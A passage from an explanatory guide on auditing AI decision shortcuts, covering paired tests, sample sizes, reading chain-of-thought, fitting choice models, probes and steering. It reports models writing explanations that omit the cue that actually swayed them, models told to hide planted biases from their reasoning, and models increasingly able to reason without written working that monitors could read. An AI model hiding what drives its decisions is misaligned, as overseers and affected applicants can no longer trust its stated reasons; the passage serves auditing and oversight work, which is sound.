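Both fit every purchase it has ever made. In general, write *R* for a goal and *p* for the planner, meaning whatever turns goals into actions, so that the agent's behaviour is *p*(*R*). Now define −*p* as a planner that treats every goal as its opposite. Then

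(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*),

so the opposite goal with the opposite planner produces the same actions. More generally, any goal at all fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

The second explanation seems absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual scientific preference for simpler accounts doesn't rule it out. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Some accounts are even shorter, such as one in which the agent values doing exactly what it does and therefore never makes a mistake. A realistic account of a person is longer because it has to specify how strongly each bias operates and when, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong accounts.

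Both explanations predict the same purchase in circumstances the record already covers, so an observer who only wants to predict the agent's choices there doesn't need to know which is right. The predictions differ once the agent improves. If a developer fixed its planning so that it always found the best way to reach its goal, the thrifty agent would carry on as before, but the other would start buying the most expensive goods it could find. Predicting which biases will vanish from a more capable AI therefore requires knowing which of its habits are biases.

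### What could separate them?

Observers have to add assumptions that they can't infer from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that people must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

One option is to assume that an agent makes only certain kinds of mistake. Abels and colleagues allowed for short-sighted planning, giving less weight to later results, repeating the last action, and occasional random choices. They estimated these tendencies together with the agent's preferences. They assumed that the agent never deliberately chooses the worst action, which rules out the reversed explanation. This approach predicted new choices better than assuming that the models planned perfectly, an assumption that can make their errors look like preferences.

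Researchers can also ask for an agent's beliefs separately and run the fire-alarm calculation backwards to infer how the agent weighs the two kinds of error. Suppose a model diagnoses an illness, and the only alternative is to declare the patient healthy. If its estimate of the chance of illness is 20%, the diagnosis makes sense only if missing the illness is at least four times as bad as a false alarm. If its estimate is 60%, the diagnosis makes sense even if missing the illness is somewhat less bad than a false alarm.

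Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied this to four models, which could also decline to decide. They asked for the probability of illness in one conversation and the decision in another, then estimated how bad each model seemed to consider each type of error. These estimates matched 61 to 82% of the models' decisions, while the models' own ratings of the errors matched only 24 to 60%. The comparison favours the estimates because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. But the estimates also helped predict how much a model's decisions would improve when the prompt told it how bad to consider each type of error. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.56.

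However, an intervention meant to change only the models' beliefs also seemed to change their preferences. When Yamin and colleagues put the true probability in the prompt, the models became less willing to defer a decision, as if deferring now carried a greater penalty.

Experiments can narrow the possibilities further. If the supplier agent's choice changes when someone reverses the order of the quotes, the agent wasn't choosing on price alone. It might value whichever supplier comes first, but almost anyone would call this a bias instead. That judgment relies on a normative assumption, though a very safe one.

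## How can an auditor find the shortcuts in an AI's reasoning?

An auditor can run a paired test, which gives an AI the same problem in two versions that differ only in a feature that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the supplier agent's quotes. The auditor can also read the AI's written reasoning, fit a formula to its past choices, or examine the activity inside its network.

### Building a paired test

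To test the agent for anchoring, an auditor could write two versions of a purchasing decision, one that mentions the price of an unrelated contract and one that replaces this with a sentence of similar length without a price, so that the number is the only difference. The decisions should look like the agent's ordinary work, because an agent that recognises a famous experiment may give the textbook answer.

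The number of answers needed depends on the size of the shift. Suppose the agent accepts a quote 50% of the time without the irrelevant price and 55% of the time with it. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this shift, which statisticians call 80% power, and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no shift. The usual approximation for comparing two proportions, which the software library *evalci* (2026) applies to tests of language models, gives

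(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

answers per version. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A common correction raises the total to about 1,600. Detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many answers.

This formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, but an auditor can compare them problem by problem. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the agent decides the same way 900 times, accepts the quote only with the irrelevant price 75 times, and accepts it only without the price 25 times. If the price had no effect, the 100 changed decisions should split about evenly, and chance would almost never produce a split as uneven as 75 to 25. Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test. Detecting a five-point shift takes about 310 pairs if a tenth of decisions change, but nearly 1,600, as before, if half of them do. An auditor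 rarely knows the rate beforehand, so it is safer to plan for 1,600.

Those pairs should come from many different problems. Asking 16 problems 100 times each also produces 1,600 answers, but repeated answers to one problem tend to agree. If *m* is the number of repeats and *ρ* is the correlation between them, the answers are worth only as much as

total answers ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 1,600 answers are worth about 77. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, used 13 repeats per task and found divisors between 2.4 and 12.4, so each set of 13 was worth between one and about five independent results. The sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same distinction. More repeats reduce the randomness in a model's answers to a question, but not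 the luck of which questions the tester picked. This is why Kraishan's five items per bias left some results uncertain.

An audit should measure shifts in both directions. If it counts only human-like errors, it will pass a model whose answers shift just as much with framing, but in the opposite direction. McNemar's test detects only an imbalance between the two directions. If the irrelevant price makes the agent accept 100 quotes it would have rejected and reject 100 it would have accepted, the changes cancel out and the test detects no effect. To catch this, the auditor can also give the agent the identical version twice and check whether adding the price changes more decisions than repetition alone does.

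An auditor can vary the stakes and the time limit to see whether a shortcut adapts to them. For example, the auditor might have the agent buy chairs for one office and then for a thousand, and let it open three documents or thirty. If the agent favours the first quote only when it can open very few documents, it is probably saving effort, and letting it open more may solve the problem. If it favours the first quote under every condition, more computation is unlikely to help.

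However, limits on reasoning only work if the model stays within them. In Kraishan's tests, 79% of DeepSeek-R1's answers exceeded the lowest limit, so an auditor should record how much reasoning a model actually did. Telling a model that a decision is important may also have no effect, as with the prizes in Zhou and Ackerman's competition experiment.

A paired test gives direct evidence that a feature affects decisions, even if the auditor has no theory of how. But it can't find a feature that nobody thought to change, such as the rings of stones used to beat KataGo. It also can't show that the feature should have been irrelevant.

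### Reading the written reasoning

A model's written reasoning can suggest features to test, but it often leaves out what swayed the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model can write a plausible explanation for an answer without mentioning the cue that produced it. Yanda Chen and colleagues found the same problem in reasoning models in 2025. Researchers usually test for this by adding a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the answer, checking whether the reasoning acknowledges it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to figures cited in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

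Young gave six kinds of hint to 12 newer models with downloadable weights. The share of hints that a model acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by kind of hint, and was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency.

An auditor's findings also depend on whether they can see the whole chain of thought or only the shorter answer written for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which models followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. Someone who read only the final answer would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of them. In 11.8% of cases, neither the chain of thought nor the answer acknowledged the hint. That share is lower than the rates in *Lie to Me* would suggest, so the figures probably depend partly on which cases researchers include and what they count as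 acknowledgement.

An auditor can learn something from the factors a model mentions in its reasoning, but a factor it leaves out may still have affected the answer. Mentioning a factor doesn't prove that it had an effect either, since a model may bring up an applicant's background only to set it aside.

The problem is likely to grow. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One of these properties is models' need to write their reasoning down. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take strong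 competition students about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take them about six minutes.

Most questions that reveal anchoring or framing take a person far less than 40 minutes. A model that can do 40 minutes of human work without writing out its reasoning could therefore reach a biased answer first and still give a clear, convincing explanation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically use one AI to read another's actions and reasoning, so automated oversight has the same weakness.

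Models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning seems to come from general improvement rather than a quirk of one model. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models that predict text better after pretraining can also solve more problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning can also make models better at controlling what their reasoning contains. Written reasoning should remain more informative on long tasks that a model can't complete without it.

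### Searching for reasons a model doesn't give

An auditor can combine paired tests with a model's written reasoning to find influences that the reasoning leaves out. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated this for hiring, loan and university admission decisions in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). A language model reads 30 applications and suggests features that might affect the outcome. For each feature, it writes one version of an application that emphasises the feature and one that removes it. Another model discards features whose two versions differ in other ways, which eliminated 42% of the suggestions.

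The audited model then decides on both versions of each application, with between 766 and 2,500 applications per feature. McNemar's test identifies the features that shift its decisions. The method reports one of these features only if the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

Testing many features can produce false alarms. With 50 irrelevant features and a 5% risk for each, an auditor should expect two or three to look important by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divided the 5% by the number of features tested, which for 50 features would mean a 0.1% risk each. This stricter standard makes the findings more trustworthy but misses some small effects.

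One pair of loan applications shows why reading the AI's explanation isn't enough. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other, though they differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern when it rejected the applicant, but said good credit outweighed the same ratio when it approved. It never cited religion. Across 2,500 applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

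All the gender effects the researchers found favoured women, and all the ethnicity effects favoured minority groups, so an audit that looked only for discrimination against those groups would have missed them. The direction of these effects is less certain than their existence, because the altered applications may have differed in ways the checks didn't catch.

To measure how much their method misses, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or penalise certain features. The method caught 85% of these planted biases when the model was told to hide them from its reasoning, and correctly left out every bias the model stated openly. Reasoning training didn't seem to make models more candid, since the method excluded 97.0% of features as openly stated for QwQ-32B, which had that training, and 97.2% for a version of Qwen2.5 without it.

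The method can test only features that a language model suggests, and it can't show whether a preference is a bias or a sensible heuristic. For example, QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't ask for it. Whether that is an error depends on the employer, since some might value the extra skill.

### Fitting a formula to choices

If an auditor has records of an AI's decisions, a psychological model can estimate how strongly a shortcut affects them. Suppose the supplier agent has chosen between two quotes several hundred times. A simple formula for its choices is

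chance of taking the first quote = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*a* + *b* × *s*)),

where *s* is how many thousand dollars cheaper the first quote is. The auditor searches for the values of *a* and *b* that make the recorded choices most probable. The number *b* measures how much the agent responds to price, and *a* measures its preference for whatever comes first.

If the best values are *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 1, the agent takes the first quote 57% of the time when prices are equal. The second quote has to be $300 cheaper to have an even chance of being chosen. So the formula puts a dollar value on the agent's habit, which neither a paired test nor the agent's written reasoning would do directly. The auditor can also use ordinary records, as long as the quotes were listed in random order. If a clerk tends to put reliable suppliers first, *a* will include the agent's preference for reliability.

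Even with random order, an agent that reads the quotes in sequence and takes the first one within budget, as Simon's satisficing would predict, would also produce a positive *a*. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the agent adds a $300 bonus to the first quote. To tell the two apart, the auditor can make the first quote slightly over budget. A fixed bonus would still help that quote, but an agent that takes the first affordable one would always reject it.

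Researchers often compare formulas using a score that rewards fit and penalises extra adjustable numbers. Schubert and colleagues used such a score in their casino experiment, which fitted separate learning rates for good and bad news. To win, the formula with the additional learning rate had to make the 96 choices in a run about ten times as probable as the simpler formula did. It won clearly, with an average probability of 93%.

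But that 93% holds only if one of the two formulas is correct, and neither allowed for habit or for learning that slows over time. An auditor should include formulas that do from the start, then check which formula predicts choices under new conditions. If the AI uses a shortcut that none of the formulas contains, it will appear only as unexplained noise or as a misleading value for something else.

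### Looking inside the network

An auditor with access to a network's internal activity can try to detect a shortcut directly. Huang and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B in their CogBias study. They trained a probe, a simple formula that classifies what the network is processing by taking a weighted sum of the numbers representing activity in one layer.

The first probe was more than 99% accurate, but it was detecting an instruction, such as to think carefully, that began all the prompts meant to produce unbiased answers. The second attempt used advice in both versions of the prompt. One version included the advice that options listed first may deserve closer consideration, and the other included the advice that order doesn't reliably indicate quality. The new probes were 97.8% accurate on average.

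This is a fairer test, but the labels still came from the prompts, not from the models' answers. It shows that a probe can detect when a model has just read advice to trust a shortcut. An auditor needs to know when a model is using a shortcut that nobody mentioned, and the probe may not detect that. Each model also needs its own probe. When Huang and colleagues applied probes trained on one model to the other, the probes were right 49.7% of the time, no better than chance.

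Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce the biases by steering, which means changing the network's activity while it answers. They took the average activity on prompts that encouraged a shortcut and subtracted the average on prompts that discouraged it. They then subtracted a multiple of this difference from the activity in one layer. The table shows how much steering reduced biased answers, averaged over both models, and how it affected Qwen's performance on 25 other tests.

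| Type of bias | Example | Reduction in biased answers | Qwen's loss on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | An irrelevant number shifts an estimate | 27.9% | 19.0 points |
| Information processing | The preferred product depends on which comes first | 28.4% | 10.8 points |
| Social | A stereotype fills in for missing facts | 29.7% | 0.3 points |
| Response | The model picks the first option in an opinion question | 26.0% | 1.1 points |

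Llama lost less than one point on average. Qwen's large losses came where it needed the strongest steering, so steering may well have done more harm than good for judgment biases.

The controls raise more doubt about what steering removed. Steering in random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one type of bias worked about as well on the others. If Huang and colleagues had isolated anchoring, steering against it should have reduced anchoring much more than order effects, and steering in a random direction should have done little. Much of the benefit may come from disturbing the network in general. Huang and colleagues also chose each setting from 93 combinations of layer and strength, using 100 examples per type of bias, so the chosen settings are likely to do somewhat worse on new examples.

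Nikankin and colleagues' work on arithmetic gives stronger evidence of a mechanism, because switching off the neurons for one rule lowered the model's accuracy most on problems where that rule applied. But that work started with known right answers and a guess about the rules, and an auditor examining a loan decision may have neither. Most outside auditors also can't see inside closed models such as Claude or GPT, so they have to rely on the developer or on other methods.

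### Correcting a bias

The easiest correction is to instruct the model to avoid a bias, but the effect varies with the bias. Bini and colleagues' instruction to act as a rational investor helped only slightly, and combining it with additional useful information didn't reduce the biases. In the CogBias tests, advising models not to rely on position raised a measure of their independence from it by 40.5%. Similar advice about judgment biases lowered accuracy by 4.4%, so an auditor can't assume that a warning about bias is harmless.

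More specific instructions may work better. Kraishan's request to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring slightly, but only in five of the seven models, and the result could be due to chance. When the auditor knows which feature causes the bias, keeping that feature from the model may be safer. A company can remove the unrelated price, or give the agent the quotes in both orders and look more closely when its choice changes.

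Retraining can have a larger effect, but a model may learn to handle the training examples without losing the underlying shortcut, as KataGo did with rings. An auditor should therefore keep whole types of problem out of the training data, as well as individual questions. If training on purchases stops an irrelevant price from affecting the agent, the auditor can try an irrelevant date in a scheduling task. Reading the agent's explanations isn't enough to confirm the improvement, because the agent might stop mentioning the price but still be influenced by it.

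### When a correction does harm

A shortcut that causes errors in a test may prevent them elsewhere. Suppose the supplier agent estimates delivery times by averaging its own guess with whatever figure appears in the request. Its own guess has an average squared error of 100. In ordinary requests the figure is an independent estimate that is equally accurate, so averaging halves the error to 50. When the figure is irrelevant, its squared error is 900, and averaging gives

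(100 + 900) ÷ 4 = 250.

If a tenth of the figures are irrelevant, the average error is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 250 = 70. Training the agent to ignore all the figures would give it a perfect score on an anchoring test but raise its average error to 100. Ignoring them all helps only if more than a quarter are irrelevant. The best correction would teach the agent to tell useful figures from irrelevant ones, which would lower the average error to 55.

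An auditor can check for this by testing the system before and after the correction on problems where the shortcut misleads, problems where it helps, and problems that test unrelated abilities. Huang and colleagues' 25 additional tests covered unrelated abilities, and without them nobody would have noticed what steering did to Qwen. But a model could keep all those abilities and still lose useful information from the figures in its prompts, so the auditor also needs the problems where the shortcut helps.

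The auditor should then weight the results by how often each kind of case occurs in the system's actual work and how much harm each error does. For a loan model that favours formal writing, this means checking whether applicants who write formally repay more often. If they don't, removing the preference shouldn't reduce accuracy. If they do, removing it will make the predictions slightly worse, and the lender has to decide whether it is fair to judge people by their writing.
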